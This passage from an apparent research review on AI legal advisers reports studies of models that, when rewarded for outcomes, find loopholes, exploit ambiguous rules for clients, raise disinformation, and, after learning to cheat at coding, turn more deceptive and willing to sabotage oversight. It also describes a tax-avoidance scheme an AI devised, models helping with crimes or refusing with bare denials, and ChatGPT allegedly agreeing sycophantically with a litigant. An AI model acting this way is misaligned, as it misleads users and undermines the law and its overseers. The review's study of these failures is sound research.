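Training helped with the real rules but gave no advantage over the best untrained method on the other two sets. The untrained model had already found more than half of the real loopholes, so much of the effect comes from giving a capable model a score to maximise. The model may also have remembered the real loopholes, since they had been in the news. But a version trained only on the real rules did better on the invented rules than a version trained on the invented rules themselves, by more than 15 percentage points at its best, which suggests the model learned something general about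 finding gaps.

Heavier penalties hardly helped. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties by 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. In the contractor case, the same increase would make the penalty $8 million and raise the expected cost of going ahead to $240,000, far more than the $50,000 saving. An optimiser would drop that plan and look for one that avoids the penalty. Asking the model to criticise its own plans didn't help much either, since it flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found.

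Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model had just learned the simulator's quirks. They asked it which plan in each of 441 pairs would score higher. It was right 54% of the time and mostly favoured whichever plan came first. They take this as evidence that the loopholes are in the rules rather than in the simulator. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because training can repeatedly reward a quirk that the model can't identify when asked. The human annotators provide better support, since they accepted about 90% of the simulator's readings of what a plan involved.

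The simulation has penalties, but unlike the legal system that lawyers advise on, it has no court that can reject a plan for defeating the purpose of a rule.

*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) did include a judge, although a crude one made up of a set of probabilities. Four kinds of player fought simulated lawsuits by requesting documents, filing motions and making settlement offers. One was a small network trained by reinforcement learning, and another was GPT-4o with no extra training. Counting a settlement as half a win, the network won 74% of the time and GPT-4o won 43%. But on an index of procedural pressure, which rises with the costs and delay a player inflicts, the network averaged about 1 and GPT-4o more than 10. The trained player was therefore much less abusive than the untrained one, even though it was directly rewarded for burdening its opponent.

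The 74% is doubtful, because the network trained against only one opponent, a player following simple hand-written rules. When every player faced every other, the network had an advantage over only that opponent.

### Rewards for persuasion and for style

The evidence that rewarding results can encourage dishonest means is clearer outside law. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences. Each model wrote two versions, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. One of their two training methods also taught the model to predict the audience's comments.

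Harmful content increased in nine of the ten reported comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In sales pitches by one model, Llama, false claims about the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6% with the second method. In social media posts by the other, Qwen, disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. But Llama's disinformation fell, and most of the pitches stayed honest. A legal adviser trained on whether clients accept its advice would face similar pressure, since a manager would probably rather hear that the plan is safe.

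*Better Call Reward* trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding it for citations, legal jargon and length rather than for any kind of result. The model's average answer grew from 107 to 193 words, and citations became about ten times as common. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7% because the share of replies with a usable answer fell from 90% to 11%.

The cause may simply be the length limit. The model had to put its answer on the last line, and replies could not exceed 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Because length earned points, the replies grew until they reached the limit, which would have cut off the answer. The results are also consistent with the model having learned not to commit to an answer. Either way, the experiment trained the model on style, not case outcomes, so it shows that a legal model will follow a badly chosen reward but is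 no evidence that rewarding outcomes produces loophole-seeking advice.

### Models that read a rule both ways

A prompt can be enough to make a model exploit an ambiguity. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to act as tax agents and keep the client's tax low. The invented tax laws were ambiguous. For example, the rate might be 30% if the client "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity", and 10% otherwise. An unmarried donor in New York would pay 30% if donating is enough by itself, but 10% if the client must also live in Texas.

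Each question also appeared with the two rates swapped. A model that always read the law the same way would therefore choose the higher rate half the time. Qwen-2.5-72B chose it about 31% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 39% and GPT-4o 44%. When the wording was clear, all three applied the law correctly in at least 97% of cases, so careless errors don't explain the low figures.

A lawyer may properly argue for whichever reading favours the client, but the best reading of a law can't depend on which one costs the client less. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the models' answers often included the claim that the government would prefer the client to pay less. Some answers gave the reason that high tax rates discourage work or encourage avoidance. The models may have been applying an interpretation of the law's purpose.

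A version with a card game avoids this problem, since the larger models correctly identified that their opponent wanted them to score few points. Claude still took the higher score about 70% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 55% of the time. These models are now old, and the study's larger reasoning models, distilled from DeepSeek R1, did not show this tendency. Choi and colleagues gave the models a goal but did not train them on outcomes, so the study shows an ability that such training could draw on.

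### AI searches for tax strategies

Real tax law is much harder to exploit than one ambiguous sentence. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) turned 36 known US tax-avoidance schemes into step-by-step plans, each of which took a specialist at least nine hours to write. For each scheme, they gave two models from 2024 the client's circumstances, the goal and the relevant law, and asked them to invent a plan. A tax expert gave full marks to 11 of 36 plans from OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of 36 from Claude 3.5.

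One of o1-preview's plans seems to be new. The taxpayer takes the largest share in a common trust fund, which makes two opposite bets, one gaining exactly what the other loses. The fund sells the losing bet first, and most of the tax loss goes to the taxpayer. The other investors then increase their share by putting in more money, so when the fund sells the winning bet later in the same tax year, most of the taxable gain goes to them. Congress had restricted such paired bets, but selling both in one year avoids the restriction.

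The models were worse at recognising plans that fail. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that it could not work. Asked whether the altered schemes were at least "viable", meaning that they had a reasonable basis in law, o3 accepted 12 and Claude 4 accepted 20. Asked whether they were correct, both rejected all 36. The researchers had, however, rewritten the altered steps until the models did so. Newer models may be better, but the gap matters for legal advice because a taxpayer can want a viable plan that would fail in court, hoping that nobody audits it. (Circular 230 forbids practitioners to count on that in written advice.)

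Model graders also agreed poorly with the expert about the invented plans, with rank correlations between 0.30 and 0.48 for the three reasoning models. Claude 4 graded half of these plans higher than the expert did. Using such a grader as the reward in training would probably produce many plans that score well but fail in practice.

### Whether bad advice spreads to other behaviour

Narrow training can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-4o, each on incorrect advice in a single field, such as law. The models then gave malicious or unethical answers to questions on other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

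Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. When a grader rewarded o3-mini for inaccurate answers, including inaccurate legal advice, broader misbehaviour followed.

Later studies disagree about how common this is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared after the model had nearly finished learning its task, so stopping training earlier often prevented it. But *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, up from less than 5% before. The effect seems to depend heavily on the model and the training data.

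Loophole advice differs from the advice in these experiments because it can be accurate. If the paperwork cuts the court risk to 30%, advice that says so is true. Wang and colleagues tested something closer to loophole-seeking, a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. It did not become broadly misaligned, but it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. If payoff training had the same effect on a legal adviser, it might hide from the firm's lawyer how its plan works, though this is a guess from one experiment on code. The damage may also be easy to undo, since about 200 examples of good behaviour were enough to reverse it in a model that Wang and colleagues had trained on insecure code.

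### When the search is proper legal work

Clients pay lawyers to find lawful ways to save money. A search through hundreds of arrangements could find one that suits both the firm and its workers better than anything the manager had in mind. Refusing to search would deprive clients of such arrangements. The last row of the table above is one example, and a model trained on a payoff reward will find it whenever it is the cheapest.

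Governments can run the same search. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) translates tax law into a formal language that a planning program can explore, so that officials can find loopholes before taxpayers do. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have given all 36 of their schemes to researchers at the IRS and published only five.

In the simulation of US drug patent law that Liu and colleagues ran, the model's first amendments matched reforms from 2003 and 2013, in that order, and later ones resembled bills that Congress has not passed. But amendments don't close all the gaps quickly. Over 100 rounds on the airline rules, the model found 65 loopholes even though the simulation added amendments along the way. In other simulations, some late plans used the original trick, with only the wording changed to fit the amendments. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to make contracts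 and bring lawsuits for themselves, and warns that they could make legal doctrine malleable. Legislators would then be amending rules against agents that can search for loopholes as fast as legislators can.

Courts can deal with loopholes more broadly than amendments can. American judges can disregard a transaction that has no economic purpose apart from saving tax, which is why KPMG needed its BLIPS clients to say they expected a profit. In disputes about worker status, judges generally look at how the work is done and give little weight to what the contract calls the worker. A good forecaster would learn this, so if it were told that supervisors still set the shifts, it should put the firm's chance of losing back at about 60%, and the paperwork would no longer be worth drafting.

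This is the best reply to the worry about loopholes, and it works well for conduct that courts are likely to see. It also gives builders a reason to make forecasters more accurate, since a crude one would give the paperwork too much weight. But a system rewarded for payoff could look for ways to keep evidence that the firm sets shifts out of court. The doctrine also doesn't make enforcement more likely. Because an inspection is so unlikely, the system would stop recommending the paperwork but still advise the firm to call its workers contractors.

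## How people act on advice about odds and advice about duty

Advice to classify the workers as contractors harms them only if the manager follows it. A manager who cared only about money would consider the 3% chance of paying and ignore the reasons for it. Real people seem to care about those reasons, and some also care whether they are breaking the law.

### Unclear law and weak enforcement

The experiments closest to the contractor question are in Feldman and Teichman's *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?* (2009). Several hundred students in Israel and the United States were each given one of several versions of a hypothetical scenario. The expected sanction was the same in every version, but the uncertainty came from imprecise law in some and from imperfect enforcement of clear law in others. The students were less likely to comply when the law was imprecise.

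Suppose one firm is clearly breaking the law and has a 30% chance of being inspected. Another is certain to be inspected but has only a 30% chance of losing in court. If the penalty is $400,000, the expected penalty is $120,000 for each firm, so Holmes's bad man would treat the two cases alike. The students' answers suggest that more managers would go ahead in the second case.

This may be reasonable. There is a 70% chance that a court will find the second firm's conduct lawful, so a manager who wants to obey the law has less reason to hold back. If this explains their choices, the students were partly taking Hart's internal point of view. Another possible explanation is that people read an unclear rule in their own favour.

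Either way, Feldman and Teichman's result suggests that doubt about the law may weaken compliance more than an equal amount of doubt about enforcement. This complicates the debate about what advisers should disclose, because Circular 230 restricts tax advisers' use of audit odds but not of court forecasts. In the contractor case, though, the two doubts are far from equal, since the 5% reduces the expected penalty much more than the 60% does. The result also comes from students answering questions about a made-up situation, with no money at stake and no workers to face afterwards.

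The name of a payment may also matter, though not to Holmes's bad man. *Are All 'Legal Dollars' Created Equal?* (Teichman and Feldman, 2007) suggests that switching to pollution taxes might change how polluters treat the price of polluting. A client may therefore respond differently if an adviser lists the $400,000 as a "cost" than if the adviser calls it a penalty for breaking the law.

Disclosing enforcement odds can also change conduct by correcting a mistaken estimate. A manager who guessed that the chance of inspection was 25% would expect a penalty of $60,000 and comply. After learning that it is 5%, the same manager would expect $12,000 and go ahead. The effect of disclosure also depends on people's attitude to uncertainty. *Ambiguity and enforcement* (Calford and DeAngelo, 2022) presents a model in which an agency that wants to minimise offending should reveal how it deploys its resources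 if offenders like uncertainty, and conceal this if they dislike it. Pepper's case for telling clients about enforcement could still hold if disclosure were found to increase offending, but the harm he concedes would be larger.

### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known evidence that a price can displace a duty comes from private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had the centres charge parents about three dollars for arriving more than ten minutes late. According to Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, the fine began after the fourth week, and the number of late parents rose significantly. The centres dropped the fine after the sixteenth week, but lateness did not fall significantly.

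Gneezy and Rustichini proposed that parents had seen punctuality as something they owed the staff, but after the fine saw lateness as a service they were buying. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) call this explanation "intuitively powerful". But the fine was small, and parents who had feared a worse reaction may have learned that they risked only three dollars. This second explanation doesn't require anyone's sense of duty to have changed, and it is closer to what happens when an adviser tells a client the odds.

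The original data don't help much in choosing between them. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini note that the first study had only weekly averages for each centre. These averages can't distinguish many parents who are late occasionally from a few who are late every day.

Deschamps and Pénin found the opposite result in Asnières-sur-Seine, a French town that began fining late parents at its 32 leisure centres in January 2013. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013, or by nearly 40%. They suggest three reasons:

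- The town consulted parents and others before it introduced the fine.
- It justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff, not by the financial cost.
- The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

Because the town did all of this at once, the figures can't show which part worked, and a year-to-year comparison can't rule out some other change. Still, the French result makes it hard to claim that money always displaces a sense of duty. If the explanation given to parents mattered, an adviser who mentions a penalty could limit this effect by also explaining what the rule is for and who loses when a firm breaks it.

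The analogy with advice is loose, however. The centres changed what lateness cost, whereas an adviser only describes penalties that already exist.

### Legitimacy and being watched

The American psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people obey the law largely because they regard it as legitimate, and that fear of punishment matters less than economists assume. He distinguishes compliance from "willing acceptance of the law", which can be seen in how people behave when nobody is monitoring them. If Tyler is right, many clients resemble Hart's puzzled man, and an adviser who answers them with odds has misjudged what they want.

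Rosen, Parker and Nielsen (2012), in *The Framing Effects of Professionalism*, found little sign of such acceptance when they surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about competition and consumer law. Firms that felt watched reported a stronger commitment to compliance. Worrying about losing money or respect was not associated with stronger commitment, but firms that worried about losing their employees' respect did more to manage compliance. Rosen and colleagues suggest that managers know their employees are watching from inside the firm.

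For such firms, learning that inspectors rarely come could remove much of their reason to comply. But the survey shows only associations, and an investigation might make a firm both feel watched and take the law more seriously. Companies may also differ from individuals, and a café owner could fit Tyler's account much better than a large corporation does.

### Lawyers and their business clients

An AI adviser should be compared with the lawyers people actually have, who don't always make their clients more willing to obey the law. In *The Two Faces of Lawyers*, Parker, Rosen and Nielsen (2009) used the same survey, along with interviews and documents, to study whether businesses that take more legal advice comply more. Some of these businesses valued compliance more, while others took a more resistant or game-playing approach.

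Much of this was the clients' choice, since businesses hired lawyers to promote compliance or to help them resist it, depending on what they already wanted. But where lawyers did influence their clients, they moved them towards game-playing. The survey measured game-playing by asking, for example, whether a wise organisation uses loopholes in the law, and whether the respondent's own organisation spent time working out how to get what it wanted without directly breaching the law. Some lawyers encouraged this attitude even in businesses committed to compliance.

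A review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell concludes that clients sometimes want their lawyers to act ethically and the lawyers talk them out of it. The reviewer cautions that this is one study of one area of Australian law. Survey data also can't easily show who influenced whom, since a firm already inclined to use loopholes may consult its lawyers more often.

### How well lawyers forecast their own cases

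Lawyers usually give clients odds that are somewhat too hopeful. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked US lawyers with a case due for trial in 6 to 12 months to state the minimum outcome they would count as a win, and their chance of doing at least that well. The researchers later learned the results of 481 cases, most of which had settled. On average, the lawyers put their chance at 64%, but they met their goal in about 57% of cases.

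| Lawyer's side | Average forecast | Goal met |
|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 65% | 52% |
| Civil defendant | 65% | 63% |
| Prosecution | 73% | 67% |
| Criminal defence | 50% | 44% |

Civil plaintiffs' lawyers, who would include the lawyer for workers suing over misclassification, had the largest gap between their forecasts and their results. Errors in both directions also offset each other in the average. Lawyers who gave themselves a 45% chance or less forecast 27% on average and succeeded 48% of the time. Civil lawyers who put their chances above 75% forecast 81% on average and succeeded 63% of the time.

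Experience made no difference to calibration. Some of the lawyers first listed reasons why they might fail, but this made no difference either, since forecasts averaged 64.3% with or without the exercise. Lawyers probably find it harder to learn because they misremember or reinterpret their goals. When asked afterwards, 66% believed they had met their goals, and two-thirds of those who had fallen short were pleased with the outcome.

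These figures can't be compared directly with the accuracy of the prediction systems described earlier, because the lawyers chose both the case and the goal, and nobody ran a system on the same cases.

Lawyers' forecasts may also simply reflect their own reading of the law, a problem that appeared in the experiments with language models too. *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?* predicts that a lawyer's estimate of what a court will do depends strongly on how the lawyer would decide the case. An experiment with 215 law students and four cases largely supported this. The paper attributes the pattern to limited knowledge of the legal standard rather than to psychological bias. Lawyers who are unsure how judges apply a test have little to rely on except their own view of it.

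### Workers who received a court forecast

The most realistic evidence on how people act on advice about odds comes from Mexico City's labour court, where most cases concern dismissed workers' claims for severance pay. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (*Information and Bargaining through Agents*, 2018) trained machine-learning models on 5,000 concluded cases and gave parties in ongoing cases a forecast for their own case.

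Both sides needed a forecast, because their estimates of their own chances of winning added up to far more than 100%. In the first phase, the forecast raised the number of same-day settlements by 75%. It had this effect only when the worker was there to receive it, and the gap in settlements was still present 42 months later, which suggests that lawyers didn't pass the information on to absent clients. Most private lawyers there take an initial fee and 30% of whatever the worker recovers, so their interests can differ from the client's.

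The typical worker seems to have benefited. Workers whose cases received forecasts were 6.7% more likely to have settled and 7.3% less likely to have lost a judgment. In a later phase, recently dismissed workers received forecasts before they had hired a lawyer. Two months later, they were 7% less likely to report being unable to afford enough food or basic services.

The forecasts helped workers cope with a system that gave them much less than the law required. The legal minimum is 90 days' wages, and workers received about half of that on average. More than half of those who won a judgment collected nothing. Some employers make new workers sign an undated letter of resignation, then add the date after firing them. Because this trick has worked in past cases, a forecast trained on those cases gives the next worker worse odds. The forecast is accurate, and a worker with rent to pay may be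 wise to act on it, but it leaves out the fact that the worker is owed the full 90 days' wages. Many workers didn't know what the law entitled them to, so a statement of their rights would also have given them new information.

### Lay people's trust in AI legal advice

A chatbot's odds will influence people only if they trust it, and experiments suggest that many do. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed UK residents advice on 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. For each participant, ChatGPT-4o had written half the answers and specialist lawyers the other half. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

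| Condition | Participants | AI advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source disclosed | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Source hidden, repeated | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People slightly preferred the AI's advice, by half a point or less, when they didn't know the source. The preference disappeared when they did know. They still rated both kinds of advice at least as highly as before, so disclosure didn't make them wary of the AI. In a third experiment, 110 other people could tell the two apart only slightly better than chance.

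Schneiders and colleagues didn't check whether the advice was correct, and the advice to comply wasn't always the better account of a person's legal duty. When a homeowner asked about a council that had rejected a metal fence, ChatGPT advised complying, but the lawyer explained that the planning rules on fences limit height, not material or colour, unless the property is listed or in a protected area.

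A confidence rating on a nine-point scale is also only an indirect sign of how someone would act, and what people say about trust varies widely. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), one respondent said they would never rely on AI in a legal dispute, while another said they would use it to find points that people had overlooked.

In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 153 accounts that people had posted on Reddit about using AI for their own legal matters. About 17% mentioned checking the advice independently, for instance against another model, a legal source or a professional. In about 20% of the threads, the user asked other Reddit users about the advice while there was still time to change course. Some people may have checked without mentioning it, and people who post about AI on Reddit aren't typical clients.

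Checking matters because people trust AI from the start and lower that trust only after learning that it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments on general, not legal, questions. In one, participants relied on the model's advice 83% of the time from the first trial. Without feedback, the models' advice changed the minds of unsure participants 89% of the time and of confident ones 44% of the time. When participants learned the right answers, they adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice.

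People seldom get such feedback on legal advice, and the feedback they do get can mislead them. If the manager calls the workers contractors, there is a 95% chance that no inspector comes. The manager could easily take the lack of an inspection as confirmation that the workers are contractors, even though an inspection was unlikely either way.

### Testing odds against duty

None of these studies compares an AI system that gives odds with one that states duties. Feldman and Teichman varied the source of legal uncertainty, the day-care studies varied a real charge, and Schneiders and colleagues varied who wrote the advice. Together they make it plausible that the framing matters, but they don't establish the size or direction of the effect. A bare "60%" might embolden a manager who takes it to mean the law is unclear, or frighten one who had assumed the plan was safe.

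A direct test must separate the form of the advice from its content. If one group of managers hears only that the workers are employees and another hears only that inspections are rare, the second group has learned a fact that the first hasn't, and any difference in how they act could come from that fact alone. A better design would give everyone the best reading, the 60%, and the 5%, and change only which came first and which the system presented as its answer. Another comparison could add or remove the 5% to measure the effect of disclosing it.

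The groups would need to be fairly large. If 40% of managers went ahead after advice that began with duty and 50% after advice that began with odds, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Participants' choices should have real consequences, such as keeping money at another participant's expense. Researchers would need to test workers separately, because the same figures could affect them differently.

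## What deployed assistants do with unlawful requests and disputes

The contractor question is hard for a chatbot partly because a lawyer may properly answer it. A request for help committing a crime is an easier case, since Model Rule 1.2(d) forbids a lawyer to give that help. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests how language models respond to such requests. Its benchmark, EVIL, contains 5,747 of them, covering 269 types of offence under Chinese and US law.

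### Requests for help with a crime

The researchers used a language model to rewrite the facts of real criminal judgments as first-person accounts in everyday words. To each account, the model added a question with one of 50 unlawful aims that legal experts had drawn up. The questions included requests for help committing the offence and for a false excuse afterwards.

Ten models answered the requests, and GPT-4o graded each answer on whether the model withheld help, whether it warned the user of the consequences and suggested a lawful alternative, and whether it named the right type of offence. GPT-4o's grades were more than 96% accurate when compared with human ratings. The table gives some of the results for the US cases.

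| Model | Withheld help | Warned and suggested an alternative | Named the offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 85% | 1% | 3% |
| o3-mini | 71% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 60% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 24% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Magistral | 25% | 17% | 18% |

The spread was even wider in the Chinese cases, where Magistral withheld help 15% of the time and Llama-3.1 83%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best there overall, withholding help in 82% of cases and naming the offence in 74%.

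Llama-3.1 was the best at withholding help, but nearly always with a bare refusal. A lawyer who said "I can't help with that" and ended the call would comply with Rule 1.2(d) but breach the duty to give candid advice. The client still wouldn't know that the plan was a crime, or whether there was a lawful way to get the same result. This matters most for Hart's puzzled man, who would drop the plan if someone explained the law to him.

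Some models made the opposite mistake. In the Chinese cases, Mistral-3.1 withheld help only 33% of the time, yet 58% of its answers included a warning and a lawful alternative. So at least a quarter of its answers warned the user and helped anyway. Those answers would have scored well on a test that counted only warnings.

The score for withholding help also fails to penalise refusals of lawful requests, because every request in EVIL is meant to be unlawful. A model that refused every question about criminal law would score 100%, even though it would turn away someone who had acted in self-defence and wanted to know what the law allows.

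Models were more willing to help with non-violent offences than with violent ones, and in the Chinese cases they were more willing where the sentence was short. They also gave more help to users who wanted a false excuse than to users who wanted help with the crime itself, by 14 to 21 percentage points for o3-mini in the US cases. This is worrying for legal advice, where a false account of the facts can be the whole scheme, as it was in KPMG's opinion letters.

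Wang and colleagues then added to each request a phrase that identified the user. GPT-4o and o3-mini helped non-White Americans about four percentage points more often than White Americans, and models were generally more likely to help people in low-prestige jobs. The extra help is with breaking the law, and many of these people can't afford a lawyer to warn them against it.

All ten models date from 2024 or 2025 and newer ones have since surpassed them, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a user would get today. More recent results measure competence instead. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) cites an October 2026 evaluation in which the leading model fully passed about a quarter of the tasks in a benchmark of legal work, but a model could do well on that benchmark and still help with anything a user asked.

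EVIL also differs from ordinary use. Its users describe a crime and make their purpose plain, whereas the manager who asks how often inspectors visit has not said why and may be planning only a civil breach. The benchmark does not measure how often real people make such requests or what they do with the answers.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Court records show real users and real consequences, but only from disputes that somebody took to court. The best-known dispute began with a disability claim that Graciela Dela Torre settled with Nippon Life Insurance Company of America in January 2024. She signed a release giving up any further action over the claim, and the court dismissed her case with prejudice, which meant she could not reopen it. About a year later she asked her lawyer whether she could reopen it anyway, and he told her the release prevented it.

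*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) recounts the rest of the story, which is mostly Nippon's version. Dela Torre uploaded her correspondence with the lawyer to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT agreed that he had, and she fired her lawyers. She wrote a motion to reopen the case with ChatGPT's help. According to the National Law Review, one argument it allegedly supplied was that her lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page.

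The court denied the motion on February 13, 2025. Dela Torre kept litigating, and Nippon counts more than 60 filings across two lawsuits. The filings allegedly included a citation to a nonexistent case and unsupported accusations against one of Nippon's in-house lawyers. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* gives the complaint's count as 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, all written with ChatGPT's help.

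Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026. Its three claims are interference with the settlement contract, abuse of process and the unlicensed practice of law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026). *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that the insurer wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. It has also asked for a permanent injunction to stop ChatGPT from giving legal advice to individuals, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*.

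If Nippon's account is right, ChatGPT's error concerned the best reading of the law, not the odds of enforcement, because it treated a binding release as open to challenge. Any court forecast that Dela Torre took from its answers was also wrong. Her lawyer's advice was right about both the law and the court, since the release barred the case and the court refused to reopen it.

The case is therefore weak evidence for preferring one kind of advice to the other. An adviser that only forecast courts would have told Dela Torre that her motion would almost certainly fail, and an adviser that only stated the law would have told her why. What she allegedly got was agreement. She had asked whether her lawyer was treating her badly, which is not a legal question, and a useful reply would have gone on to the legal question underneath, whether he was right about the release. (A good adviser would also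 have asked about the blank page, because federal courts can set aside a final judgment in a few circumstances, such as fraud.)

The motion then made the problem worse. A lawyer who drafts a motion can tell the client separately that it will probably lose, but someone working alone with a chatbot may see only the confident draft and mistake it for advice.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the underlying failure was design rather than hallucination, the tendency of models to invent facts and sources. This seems right about the main dispute. The invented citation was a separate fault, and the release would still have been an obstacle if every citation in the motion had been genuine.

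### Whether a chatbot can practise law

American states bar people from practising law without a licence unless they are representing themselves. In Illinois, the Attorney Act, from the mid-1800s, bars unlicensed persons from practising, and a 1917 act bars corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers the 1917 act the obvious fit for a company whose chatbot allegedly gave legal advice, but Nippon relied on the Attorney Act.

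In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). Not being a lawyer is a weak defence, since Nippon's complaint is that something without a licence did a lawyer's work. The real issue is whether ChatGPT practised law. A friend who wrote Dela Torre's motions for her would plainly have broken the law, in Kalish's view, but the publisher of a book of legal forms would not have. ChatGPT applied the law to her facts, as the friend would, but like the book, it is a product she chose to use, and she filed its output under her own name.

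OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that the other two claims require, because it generates text by predicting the most appropriate sequence of words. Kalish objects that this is inconsistent with the company's praise of ChatGPT, in the same filing, as a tool that "advances access to justice". But the two statements are compatible, because a tool can help someone without intending anything, as a calculator does with a tax return.

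Nippon's better reply is about OpenAI's own conduct rather than the model's. Nippon argues that OpenAI is responsible for how it trained its product, and alleges that OpenAI knew of Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors users' chats. Nippon has also cited a report in which OpenAI described its AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal when they hacked another company. That is weaker evidence, because engineers often describe software this way without meaning that it has intent in the legal sense.

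When Kalish wrote on October 9, 2026, the court had not ruled on OpenAI's request. The most recent ruling on the substance of Dela Torre's dispute was against her. A decision for OpenAI would not mean that ChatGPT's advice was sound, and a decision for Nippon at this stage would only allow the lawsuit to continue.

Nippon is an odd plaintiff for the licensing claim. In *Robb v. Smith*, an 1841 case that Kalish describes, the Illinois Supreme Court said the licensing requirement protects the client against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". On Nippon's account, Dela Torre received the bad advice, but the plaintiff is her opponent. The injunction would also affect many people with better claims than hers. If it stopped the contractor firm's workers from asking a chatbot about their rights, the firm would still have its lawyer.

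In 2024, a New York State Bar Association task force accepted that AI could help underserved people get legal guidance but warned that the same help could amount to unauthorised practice, according to NYSBA's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era*. New York legislators have since advanced a narrower bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. Because the bill targets deception about who is giving the advice, it would probably not have helped Dela Torre, who had a real lawyer and preferred what the chatbot told her.

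### AI-written complaints in federal courts

One lawsuit can't show how common such cases are, but federal court statistics give some idea of the scale among people who file. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that the share of non-prisoner civil cases with a self-represented party was about 11% for many years and reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025.

Kalish writes that two recent studies found AI-flagged writing in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers. The 18% comes from Shah and Levy, whose sample also included complaints written by lawyers. They ran 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share flagged then rose from 1% in 2023 to 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With 200 complaints, the margin of error puts the last figure between about 13%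 and 24%.

The other study, *Artificial Access to Justice* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), looked only at self-represented plaintiffs. It scored their complaints on features typical of AI prose, such as sentences of similar length and frequent use of certain words. Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT existed, so the study subtracted the earlier rate. This left 13.9% of complaints written without a court's standard form. A fuller account, *The New Pro Se* (2026), gives a figure of 9.8% when form complaints are included.

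That estimate covers the period from ChatGPT's release to 2025, and use rose throughout, so the current share among people without lawyers could well be above 18%. Neither method detects people who ask a chatbot for advice and then write the complaint themselves.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises Shah and Levy's reliance on the detector, because the benchmark they cite for its accuracy did not include legal text, and notes that such tools can wrongly flag people who are not native English speakers. The single hit among 800 older complaints is a fairly good answer to the first point. It is a weaker answer to the second, because the archive they used underrepresents self-represented people, whose writing is the most likely to cause trouble. (The response also treats all 1,600 complaints as coming from people without lawyers, which is a mistake.)

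Its stronger criticism is that something other than AI may be driving people to court without lawyers. Filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, while household debt was growing. In 2025, federal agencies cut back enforcement that would have spared some people from suing for themselves. Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that produces legal AI benchmarks, tried to isolate the change by comparing non-prisoner cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts. Self-representation outside prison rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to the petitions, or 5.7 points after adjusting for the earlier trend. The comparison helps rule out causes that affected all litigants in a district. But credit card debt and weaker consumer protection also affect people outside prison much more than prisoners, so it can't separate their effects from those of chatbots.

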